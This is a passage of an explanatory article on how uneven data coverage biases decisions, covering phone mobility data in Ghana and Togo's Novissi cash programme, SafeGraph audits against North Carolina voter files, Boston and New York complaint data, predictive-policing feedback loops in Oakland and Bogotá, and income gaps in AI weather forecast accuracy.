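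The Ghanaian figures cast doubt on the assumption that the overestimate is constant. Across five measures, Hosner and colleagues found biases from −1 to +18 points in the country's 16 regions and from −6 to +31 points in 177 districts. Some of the spread between districts must be chance, since the survey averaged only about 174 people in each. Even so, health planners who compared districts using phone data could send staff to the wrong ones.

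Mobility estimates also depend on the type of phone. Milusheva, Björkegren and Viotti (2021) found in *Assessing Bias in Smartphone Mobility Estimates in Low Income Countries* that estimates from smartphones in Uganda may differ by as much as 40% from those for the basic phones most people there use. Evidence that call records are adequate in a country therefore doesn't show that app traces from the same country are.

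The Kenyan result also does not hold in some places. Blake, Hazel and colleagues interviewed members of a highly mobile population in Namibia for *Disparities in mobile phone ownership reflect inequities in access to healthcare*. Phone owners travelled more than non-owners and had better access to health care. Few of the people interviewed owned phones, so phone data would have missed most of the destinations the group reported. It would also have missed phone owners' trips to areas without reception, which tended to be the areas most in need of health services. The study was small, but it gives a strong reason not to use phone data to track an outbreak in a region like this one.

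### Checking location data against voter records

When the data contain no personal details, an auditor needs an outside source to learn who is missing. SafeGraph used the census to audit its own data. The company assigned each device to the neighbourhood where it spent most nights, gave it that neighbourhood's average racial mix, and compared the national totals with the population. SafeGraph concluded that its data were well sampled. But even if half a neighbourhood's residents are Black, Black residents may have more or fewer than half the devices there. Some neighbourhoods also had four times as many devices as people.

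Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, used voter files, a better register for the purpose. These files list each person's age, usually their race, and whether they voted in person on election day. The researchers matched 539,607 voters in North Carolina's 2018 general election to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data. For each place, they took the visits recorded on election day and subtracted the average for the day before and the day after, to remove people who had come for other reasons. They then divided the remaining visits by the number of voters to get the place's coverage, which they define as the proportion of real visits that the data captured.

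Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). Correlations this weak could come from the buildings rather than the voters, so the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays, using the election-day voters each time. Neither correlation was as negative on any of those days as on election day.

Smartphone ownership can explain much of the age gap. In 2019, 53% of Americans over 65 had a smartphone, compared with 96% of those aged 18 to 29. It can hardly explain the racial gap, because ownership was 82% among White people, 80% among Latinx people and 79% among African Americans. The rest may come from differences in which apps people use, whether they share their location or how good their reception is, but the study could not separate these factors.

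Coston and colleagues examined how the gap could affect policy by supposing that officials handed out supplies such as masks in proportion to recorded visits. They split the polling places into four groups, using the median share of older voters and the median share of non-white voters.

| Polling places | Share of actual voters | Share of supplies based on SafeGraph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
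| Younger, whiter | 25% | 33% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 35% | 33% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 18% | 19% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 21% | 13% | −37% |

Out of 1,000 boxes of masks, polling places with older and less white voters would get about 130, although their share of voters entitled them to 210. COVID-19 was especially dangerous for older people and had hit minority communities hard, so the places with the greatest need would get too few masks. The shortfall can be this large even though the correlations are weak, because the data for individual polling places were very noisy (those with 20 extra devices had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters). This noise weakens a correlation across places, but much of it averages out when places are grouped.

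No agency allocated masks this way, although the CDC and several American cities used SafeGraph data in their pandemic work. The data missed more visits at polling places with many older or non-white voters, but the findings are about places rather than individuals, so they don't establish that those voters were the ones missing.

Few later audits have had a register this detailed. *Time Profile of U.S. Neighborhoods* (2025) checks a similar American dataset by correlating each area's device count with its population, and argues that demographic bias is probably minimal because phone use is widespread. That check could not have found the problem in North Carolina, because an area can have the expected number of devices even if hardly any belong to its older residents.

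Cabrera and Rowe, in *Making hidden biases visible in population location data from mobile phones*, offer a standard method for data without personal details. It measures coverage in each area and then tries to explain the differences between areas. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) takes a similar approach in Mexico, comparing each municipality's 2020 census count with user counts from Facebook and from a company that combines data from many apps. It finds that the bias depends on both the source and the place, so a correction for one supplier's data may be wrong for another's.

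Call records can also underrepresent rich people. In Santiago, Chile, the highest-income group made up 31.1% of the census population but only 14.4% of the people in one set of call records, a representation ratio of 0.46. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression* (2026) reports that every poorer group was better covered. Phone ownership probably doesn't explain the gap, because the dataset included no more than 7% of any group. The richest group had a typical travel radius of 27.4 km, compared with 21.5 km for the poorest, so a plain average of these records would understate travel, whereas in Ghana a plain average would overstate it. Weighting the records to match the census can correct the Santiago average if the rich people in the records travel as much as those who are missing.

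### Cash aid in Togo

Travel estimates based on phone records can be accurate even for people missing from the data, provided they travel in the same way as the people included. But when a programme uses each person's phone records to decide whether they get aid, a poor woman without a phone isn't helped by the records of an equally poor neighbour.

Togo's government faced this problem with Novissi, an emergency programme launched in April 2020. People registered by phone and received about US$10 every two weeks as mobile money, which avoided face-to-face contact during the pandemic. The first phase paid informal workers in and around the capital. For a second phase in the countryside, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. But it had no register of household incomes, and the last census, from 2011,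 contained no information on poverty.

Aiken and colleagues helped to design a substitute. They used satellite-based wealth estimates to choose the cantons, then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers there about their possessions and living conditions, and estimated each person's daily consumption from the answers. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict that estimate from hundreds of features of phone use, such as where calls took place, how much calling happened at night and how much mobile money the person held. The programme could afford to pay 29% of registrants, so it paid those with the lowest predicted consumption.

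The study measured exclusion error, the share of the truly poorest 29% whom a method fails to select. It also used data from an earlier household survey to simulate a nationwide programme.

| Method of selection | Exclusion error, 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error, whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
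| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Full registry: index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Full registry: ten-question poverty score | Not measured | 40% |
| Full registry: formula fitted to consumption | Not measured | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Targeting by phone records missed 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the two geographic methods. In the national simulation, it missed 9% to 35% more than a full household registry would have. The registry was hypothetical, and its best result is probably overstated, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey and such formulas lose accuracy as they age. Phone targeting also lost precision with age, by 10% to 14% when the model or its data were about 18 months old, which is nearly as much as it had gained over geographic targeting. The rural test is limited because it measured true poverty with a formula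 that explains only about half of the variation in consumption.

Both tests covered only phone users. The rural sample came from the operators' own records, and the national simulation used only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households whose phone numbers appeared in the records. Households that gave no number were poorer, with average consumption of $1.75 a day per person compared with $2.56, though some of them may have had a phone and declined to give the number. The 53% exclusion error therefore does not count many of the people most likely to be excluded.

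The paper reports the other losses separately. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. About 27% of registrations had no poverty score because they matched no phone history, perhaps often because the person had just bought a SIM card. The model then identified 47% of the poor. If poor voters passed each step independently at these average rates, only about 10% of them would have received money. A perfect model would have raised that to about 21%. These figures are rough because the steps are not really independent, but they suggest that improving the algorithm alone could not have reached most poor people.

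Women were particularly likely to be excluded before the algorithm had any effect, because 33% of women in rural Togo owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they checked only households already linked to a phone record. Sharing phones helped somewhat, because 77% of rural households had at least one and Novissi let several people register on the same phone, each with their own SIM card and voter ID.

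People without access to a phone would also have been excluded under geographic targeting, because the programme paid by mobile money. The study gives good reason to choose recipients from phone data when a programme pays by phone and no better method exists. It does not show that this is better than handing out cash in person to everyone in the poorest villages. Aiken and colleagues recommend using phone data to supplement traditional methods, mainly in crises where other data are missing or out of date.

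Later work has the same limit. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in Afghanistan that identified poor households more accurately by combining phone data with survey answers, but still could not cover households without phones. Collecting data on those households costs money that could otherwise go to recipients. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) models this choice for a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia. The administrators can either pay more households or survey more of them, and a household without data cannot be individually selected, however poor it is.

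## City complaints and police records: data on reports, not on events

Phone data miss people whom a census can at least count. No census counts potholes, fallen trees or burglaries. A city mostly learns of one because a resident reports it or an official comes across it, so

recorded count = true count × recording rate

The recording rate is the share of events that end up in the records. Suppose two districts have 300 potholes each, and residents report 60% of them in the first district and 20% in the second. The city's map will show 180 potholes in the first and 60 in the second, and crews who follow it will do three times as much work in the first. The map would look the same if residents reported 60% in both districts and the second had only 100 potholes, so an official can't tell from the counts alone whether the second district has fewer potholes or a lower recording rate.

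### Boston's pothole app

Boston's Street Bump app used a phone's motion sensor and GPS to log jolts while its owner drove, so nobody had to file a complaint. Writers on biased data often cite it as a warning because poorer and older people were less likely to own smartphones, so their streets would get fewer repairs.

Accounts of Boston's Street Bump app often leave out who collected the first data. Moskowitz (2012), in *App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston*, reported that 25 city employees tested the app, switching it on whenever they drove. Planetizen's *A Smooth Process for Detecting Potholes* also describes a trial by city inspectors before the public release. Residents' phone ownership could not have skewed those data, although the employees' routes could have. Once the public joined in, phone ownership could skew the data too. The City of Boston's *Street Bump* page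 says that "everybody has a smartphone" and mentions no correction for ownership, but it gives no evidence that any neighbourhood lost repairs.

The city's rule for sending inspectors could have amplified the effect of uneven use. According to the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, the city sent inspectors when numerous users had recorded a bump in the same place. Suppose the threshold was three recordings a month, and the average pothole was recorded three times a month in one district and once in another. If drivers hit potholes independently, 58% of potholes in the first district would reach the threshold, compared with 8% in the second, so a threefold difference in recordings would lead to about a sevenfold difference in the share of potholes inspected.

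The app also showed that residents' complaints misrepresented what was wrong with the roads. Residents mostly complained about potholes, but sunken or raised manhole covers and grates caused eight times as many bumps as potholes did, according to Moskowitz's report, or four times as many, according to the city's later account. Boston and the utility companies then fixed 1,250 of the worst covers. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, describes a newer approach in which a sensor vehicle drives every street, regardless of who lives there. Cracked pavement made up 64% of its detections. This works for road surfaces, but a city can't measure most other problems this way.

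### What duplicate reports reveal in New York

New York's 311 service receives more than 3 million reports a year. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to estimate how readily residents report problems when the number of problems is unknown. The method relies on several people reporting the same problem, such as a fallen tree.

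The pothole example shows how duplicate reports help separate differences in reporting from differences in the number of potholes. Suppose every pothole lasts equally long and passers-by report it independently at a steady rate. If 60% of potholes in the first district get at least one report, the average pothole there gets 0.92 reports; if only 20% do in the second, the average is 0.22. The first district would then have about 95 duplicate reports on its 180 known potholes, and the second about 7 on its 60. If the districts differed only in their number of potholes, they would have the same number of duplicates per known pothole.

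Nobody knows when a problem began, so the researchers start the clock at the first report. They stop it when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after 100 days at most, and count the reports that arrive in between. The simplest estimate of the reporting rate λ is

λ = total duplicate reports / total days observed

and the average delay before a first report is 1/λ. For example, 60 duplicates over 3,000 days of observation give a rate of 0.02 a day and an average delay of 50 days. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate remains valid even if the city inspects a problem sooner because many people have complained about it.

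They applied a more complex version to 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The parks department had marked duplicates only for the 63% of requests it inspected, and cleaning the data left 81,638 separate incidents. The model adjusts for the type of problem, the tree's size and condition, and the inspector's risk score.

| Problem with an average-sized tree | Estimated delay, Manhattan | Estimated delay, Queens |
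|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, medium risk score | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewer or pavement, low risk score | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

In a finer comparison of more than 2,000 census tracts, residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar problems three times as fast as residents of Queens. Reporting was faster in tracts that were denser, richer or whiter, or that had more graduates, but each association was modest. A tract whose share of white residents was one standard deviation above average had a reporting rate about 6% higher. The researchers also analysed 949,352 requests in Chicago and again found large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the demographic patterns differed.

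Counting complaints would have given a different picture. Residents of Queens filed 90,930 of the tree requests and residents of Manhattan filed 14,702, and across New York the number of known incidents per tree was slightly lower where residents reported faster. Differences in reporting are only part of the inequality in service. The city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within two days of when they occurred in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly, but the city was slow to fix them.

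The researchers could check their estimated delays using Tropical Storm Isaias, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. The storm hit on August 4, 2020, and the department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of about 200. Estimated and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88 after the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore much better for comparing neighbourhoods than for estimating when a particular branch fell.

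The method also assumes that reports are independent and that the city logs duplicates. Independence is reasonable for a pothole but not for bedbugs in a flat, where the likely complainants talk to each other. The main model also assumes that about 66% of incidents everywhere can't attract a duplicate, for instance because an official has marked the tree as already reported. A version without this assumption gave similar results. A harder problem is that conspicuous incidents are more likely to enter the data at all. If a district has many hidden problems that the model can't distinguish from visible ones, the model will overestimate the district's reporting rate.

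The parks department was considering several responses, including inspecting areas with low reporting and ordering its queue by the estimated time a problem occurred instead of the time of the first complaint.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Police officers, unlike most city inspectors, create many of their own records as they patrol. If they patrol one district more, they will find more crime there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined how this affects software that forecasts where crime will happen.

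"To Predict and Serve?" (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug crimes in Oakland's police records with an estimate of where drug users lived. The estimate applied a national health survey to a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as elsewhere, although the estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city.

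Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor of such software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. In a second test, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they fed the extra records back into the algorithm, it predicted a growing gap between the targeted places and the rest.

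The estimate can't reveal a local concentration such as an open-air drug market, because it relies on national survey answers. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. Errors in the estimate seem unlikely to account for a 200-fold difference.

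PredPol's better objection was that it did not forecast drug crime. It told Mic, for the article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thus accepted the point about drug records, but the dispute over burglaries and other crimes that victims report remained.

### The feedback loop as an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district, and each ball stands for a recorded incident. Every morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers an incident, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

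Suppose the districts have equal crime, the officer finds an incident on every patrol, and the urn starts with one ball for each. This is what happens if the officer draws district A three times running:

| Morning | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The officer visits a single district on all three days half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if a coin toss chose the district each day. The urn eventually settles on a fixed split, and from this start every split is equally likely. If it starts instead with 90 balls for A and 10 for B, A's share will usually settle near 90%. The officer never learns that the districts are the same, because the records mostly reproduce the starting counts and early luck.

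If the crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other. With rates that close and ten balls each at the start, the second district's share would typically reach 90% only after hundreds of billions of recorded incidents, so in practice the inherited records matter far more than the difference in crime rates.

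The team also ran the model with Oakland's numbers. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, while the survey-based estimates were 3.69 and 2.36 drug incidents a day. Policing in proportion to those rates would send 61% of patrols to the first area. The records send 98.9% there on the first day, and in simulations lasting 1,000 days the share went to 100%. (In these runs 1% of the balls vanished each day, to imitate software that forgets old crimes.)

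They correct for this by discarding more of the incidents found in places that police visit often. After finding an incident, the officer draws a second ball and records the incident only if the colours differ. In the 80/20 urn, the officer goes to A 80% of the time and keeps 20% of the incidents found there, and goes to B 20% of the time and keeps 80%. Each district therefore gains 0.16 balls a day on average, which matches their equal crime. In the simulations, this brought the split close to the true rates. Another option is to keep every record but give less weight to those from places that police visit more often, as survey statisticians do with people who were more likely to be sampled.

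Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive no matter where the officer is. If accurate reports and discovered incidents count equally in the Oakland example, the urn's formula gives the first area about 66% of patrols, only five percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

### Victim reports in Bogotá

Most police records start with a report from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims or witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene make about 6%. But many victims never report. *Crime Underreporting in Latin America and the Caribbean* uses surveys in ten countries to estimate that about three in four crimes go unreported.

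*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether software trained only on victims' reports would avoid the bias. The researchers used a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked 50 hot spots, the one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime.

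| District | Victims in half a year | Share who reported | Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | Predicted hot spots, relative to the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 23 | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 36 | 126% |

Usaquén had more victims per resident but fewer records, and the model missed most of its hot spots. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. Patrols in this simulation had no effect on crime or on records, so unequal reporting produced these disparities without any feedback.

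The obvious correction, dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate, brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth. But it often picked the wrong cells, because it raises the prediction for every cell in a district by the same factor and can't show where the unreported crimes took place. Correcting each cell would require surveying hundreds of tiny areas separately. Interviewers would also have to ask where each crime happened, since victims are often robbed away from home.

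The model's errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest districts, while the model over-predicted crime in working-class Kennedy and middle-class Antonio Nariño. American evidence on who reports crime is also mixed, so victim reports may not always understate crime in poor or minority areas.

### The defence, and what field trials measured

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in response to the simulations. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 small boxes to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others.

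The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. On the algorithm's days, arrests across each division stayed level or fell slightly, but arrests inside the boxes on the maps roughly doubled. The boxes also had more recorded crime, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third. Crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the difference is too uncertain to show that the algorithm did better.

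This is good evidence that the software did not noticeably change who was arrested. It can't show that the patrols were fair, because analysts using the same crime reports may also have sent officers to the wrong places. The Markup (2021) makes a similar point about the founders' claim that the software was no worse than human analysts. Dividing arrests by recorded crime also makes the result depend on the share of crimes that are reported. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure stops and searches or tell whether arrests in general were biased, and they warn against assuming the same result for software trained on arrests.

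Human analysts do seem prone to neglecting reporting rates when they compare crime levels. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, gave 182 Colombian police captains pairs of imaginary neighbourhoods and paid them for saying which had more crime. A neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate would have 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate would have 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them did not help on average, because the officers who most needed its advice overrode it.

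Trials elsewhere had mixed effects on crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant reduction, and one in Pittsburgh where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so arrests could hardly have driven a feedback loop there. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the Pittsburgh project chose offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. That choice weakens the loop in Ensign's model but doesn't remove the differences between victims that distorted the Bogotá forecasts.

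### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the best-known place-based predictive policing product, in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. The practice of sending patrols where the records are densest continues. Colombian station commanders still receive regular briefings that map the number of crime reports in their area, as González and colleagues describe, although victims report only 45% of crimes in Bogotá and 16% in rural areas, according to a more recent national survey. In the United States, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) still lists predictive policing among the most debated police strategies.

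Researchers have not solved the problem of crimes missing from police records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, treats the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that happened and lists this among its limitations. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime records and flags those whose reporting looks unusual for their group, without claiming to estimate how much crime is missing. An auditor could use the flags to decide where to run a victim survey.

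Some newer systems select people instead of places. Techdirt (September 2026) describes a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass drivers' details to local police, who stop them without suspicion of a specific crime. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they stop. If the units use those finds to choose the next drivers, they will face the same problem as the officer with the urn.

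## Weather observations: when the test data have the same gaps as the training data

Some parts of the world have far more weather instruments than others. The dataset used to train most AI weather models still has a value for every place and hour, because a physics-based forecast model has filled the gaps. Researchers often test the AI models against the same dataset, so a model that reproduces any error in the filled-in values gets a good score.

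### How ERA5 fills the gaps

Weather stations measure conditions near the ground, and balloons carry instruments called radiosondes up through the atmosphere. Satellites cover almost the whole planet, but they mostly measure radiation, from which forecasters infer temperature, humidity and rain. A reanalysis combines these observations with a forecast model to reconstruct past weather on a complete grid. The standard reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) compared six prominent AI weather models, all trained on ERA5.

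The reconstruction works in short cycles. The forecast model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere and runs forward a few hours. The system compares this short forecast with new observations and moves the estimate towards them, and the corrected estimate (the analysis) starts the next run. For a single temperature at a single place, the correction is

analysis = forecast + w × (observation − forecast), with w = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

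where σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the forecast is 24°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a station reads 21°C with a typical error of 1°C. Then w is 0.8 and the analysis is 21.6°C. With no observation to use, the analysis stays at 24°C. The finished dataset has a number in both cases.

The real system corrects the whole atmosphere at once, so satellites and distant stations also affect its estimates for places with no station. But a missing station can affect more than one variable. Slides from ECMWF (2026) show that station readings of temperature and humidity also correct the model's soil moisture, which affects later temperatures.

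Rainfall data depend even more on the model. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that ERA5 takes in temperature and pressure observations directly, whereas its rainfall comes from the model's own physics. An AI model that learns rainfall from ERA5 is therefore largely learning another model's output. They also note that ERA5 agrees less well with observations in South America, Central Africa and Southeast Asia than elsewhere, and that in the Amazon it uses fixed land-use maps, which miss deforestation, and underestimates climate trends that ground stations have recorded. Other researchers have found systematic temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands.

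### Where the stations are

To compare wind forecasts in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) started with 16,367 station sites worldwide and kept the 9,246 where no more than 5% of dates between July and November 2025 had missing data.

| Latitude | Usable stations | Share of stations | Share of Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| North of 20°N | 7,533 | 81% | 33% |
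| 20°S to 20°N | 799 | 9% | 34% |
| South of 20°S | 914 | 10% | 33% |

Ocean accounts for part of the difference, because the northern band has about twice as much land as the tropical one. The northern band still has about five times as many usable stations per square kilometre of land. Europe lies entirely in the northern band, and most of sub-Saharan Africa lies in the tropical one. But the ratio is only a rough guide to the contrast between Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, because the northern band also includes North America and China, and the tropical band also includes much of Brazil and Indonesia.

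*Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (Linsenmeier and Shrader, 2023) reports that poorer countries have fewer land stations and radiosondes, and that the ones they have report less often. Lower spending explains much of this. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* cites figures showing that low-income countries spend 15 to 20 times less per person on weather and climate information than high-income countries, although they spend a larger share of their national income on it.

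### Four findings that seem to conflict

In *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader found that physics-based models' temperature forecasts for a week ahead in high-income countries are, on average, more accurate than their next-day forecasts in low-income countries. Forecasts have improved everywhere since 1985, but the gap has persisted. The headline comparison doesn't specify the reference data or the measure of accuracy, and a plain average across countries mixes the effects of wealth and latitude. In the 2023 abstract, Linsenmeier and Shrader attributed the gap to unequal observing networks; in the revised abstract, they added that the weather itself is harder to predict in some regions.

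The SAFE benchmark gives almost the opposite result for AI models. Masi and Balestriero compared forecasts for every 12 hours of 2020 with ERA5 and grouped the grid points by country income. They scored temperature about 1.5 km above sea level and the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up. In 12-hour forecasts, four of the six models had their largest errors in low-income countries, with one trivial exception for the 500-hectopascal height. By 48 hours, errors rose with income in all six models, and the gap kept growing in longer forecasts.

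| Lead time | Temperature gap, Pangu-Weather | Temperature gap, FuXi | Height gap, Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.08°C | 0.06°C | 0.2 m |
| 48 hours | 0.11°C | 0.09°C | 4 m |
| 5 days | 0.72°C | 0.69°C | 22 m |
| 10 days | 2.00°C | 1.60°C | 61 m |

Each figure is the largest difference in root mean squared error between any two income groups. At 12 hours, the disadvantage of poor countries is tiny, but differences between individual countries are already much larger, at about half a degree for most of the models.

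Olivetti and Messori (2025), in *Whose weather is it?*, asked whether everyone gains when an AI model replaces a physics-based one. Using ERA5 as the reference, they compared ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with its physics model, IFS, on near-surface temperature, wind and extremes. AIFS did better across most regions, but it worked best on average in rich, densely populated areas. Mozaffari and colleagues cite this as evidence that wealthier regions see greater improvements. But the poster for *Whose weather is it?* defines fairness by the proportion of grid points where AIFS has the lower error, so a point counts the same whether the error falls by a hundredth of a degree or by a whole degree.

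ECMWF then repeated the exercise with one of the same researchers. *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) covers temperature two metres above the ground in the mid-latitudes in summer 2025. For each kind of area, the researchers divided the share of points where AIFS gave the better forecast by the same share for the whole region. If AIFS did better at 70% of all points and 63% of urban ones, the urban factor would be 0.9. Flat terrain mattered most in the northern hemisphere and ocean in the southern, while the signals for income and cities were weaker. In ECMWF's description of the northern chart, high-income areas have the lowest factor of the four kinds of area. The poster's finding about wealth therefore may not hold within the mid-latitudes.

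Kocsis and Baran compared AIFS and IFS wind speed forecasts with station measurements and found no clear spatial pattern in which model was better. An income gap in accuracy is still possible, because both models could be much worse in poor countries even if they matched each other everywhere.

| Study | Reference data | Variable | Measure | Treatment of latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masi and Balestriero | ERA5 | Temperature and pressure height aloft | Root mean squared error | Weights cells by area only |
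| Olivetti and Messori | ERA5 | Near-surface temperature and wind | Share of points where AIFS has the lower error | Regression, with latitude as an example of a control |
| Ben Bouallègue and colleagues | ECMWF's operational analysis | Temperature at 2 m | Share of points where AIFS has the lower error | Mid-latitudes only, hemispheres separate |
| Kocsis and Baran | 9,246 stations | Wind at 10 m | Continuous ranked probability score | Three latitude bands |

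The continuous ranked probability score compares a whole range of forecast outcomes with what happened. Weighting cells by area, as SAFE does, stops the crowded grid points near the poles from counting too much, but it does not separate the effect of wealth from that of distance from the equator.

### Why errors grow faster in rich countries

Most low-income countries are in or near the tropics, where the temperature changes less from one day to the next than in Canada or Germany. ForecastWatch, a company that evaluates forecasts, notes that it is hard to make a better forecast there than repeating today's weather. Where the weather is steady, a forecast can have a small error in degrees and still be useless.

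Let σ be the normal spread of temperatures at a place and r the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For an unbiased forecast that minimises squared error,

root mean squared error = σ × √(1 − r²)

The table gives invented values for a tropical place where σ is 1°C and a mid-latitude place where it is 5°C.

| Lead time | Tropical correlation | Tropical error | Mid-latitude correlation | Mid-latitude error |
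|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.60 | 0.80°C | 0.99 | 0.71°C |
| 7 days | 0.30 | 0.95°C | 0.70 | 3.57°C |

As in SAFE, the tropical place has the larger error after one day and by far the smaller error after seven. Yet the seven-day mid-latitude forecast correlates more strongly with the outcome than the one-day tropical forecast, as Linsenmeier and Shrader report. The two findings are compatible if Linsenmeier and Shrader's measure of accuracy accounts for how much the weather normally varies.

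Real forecasts show the same tendency. Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026), in *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, mapped the correlation between three-day forecasts and the weather that followed. For temperature and wind, the correlation was highest in the middle and high latitudes, where most rich countries lie and where SAFE's errors in degrees grow fastest. A direct test would divide each of SAFE's errors by the local spread. Masi and Balestriero mention the anomaly correlation, a common measure that does not depend on the variable's scale, but they reported root mean squared error because it is closer to what developers train the models to minimise.

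FuXi may come out as the fairest model on this measure at long lead times partly because its forecasts are smoother, and so give everyone less detail. By the formula, a forecast that has lost all its skill has an error of about 1.4σ if its temperatures still vary as much as real weather, but only σ if it always gives the average. Smoothing therefore shrinks the errors, and with them the gap between income groups. FuXi uses separate models for different ranges of lead time, and its gap drops below those of its rivals soon after day five, so a switch to a smoother model could explain the drop.

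Variability is probably not the whole explanation. Keane, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications for Forecasting*, compared rainfall forecasts for tropical Africa and Europe using satellite estimates of rain. Their score sets each place's threshold from its own rainfall record, so a wider range of rainfall does not by itself make the score worse. European forecasts were better at short lead times and on small scales, but African forecasts were better after five to seven days when the researchers averaged rainfall over large areas. Two AI models, FuXi and GraphCast, showed the same crossover as the physics models.

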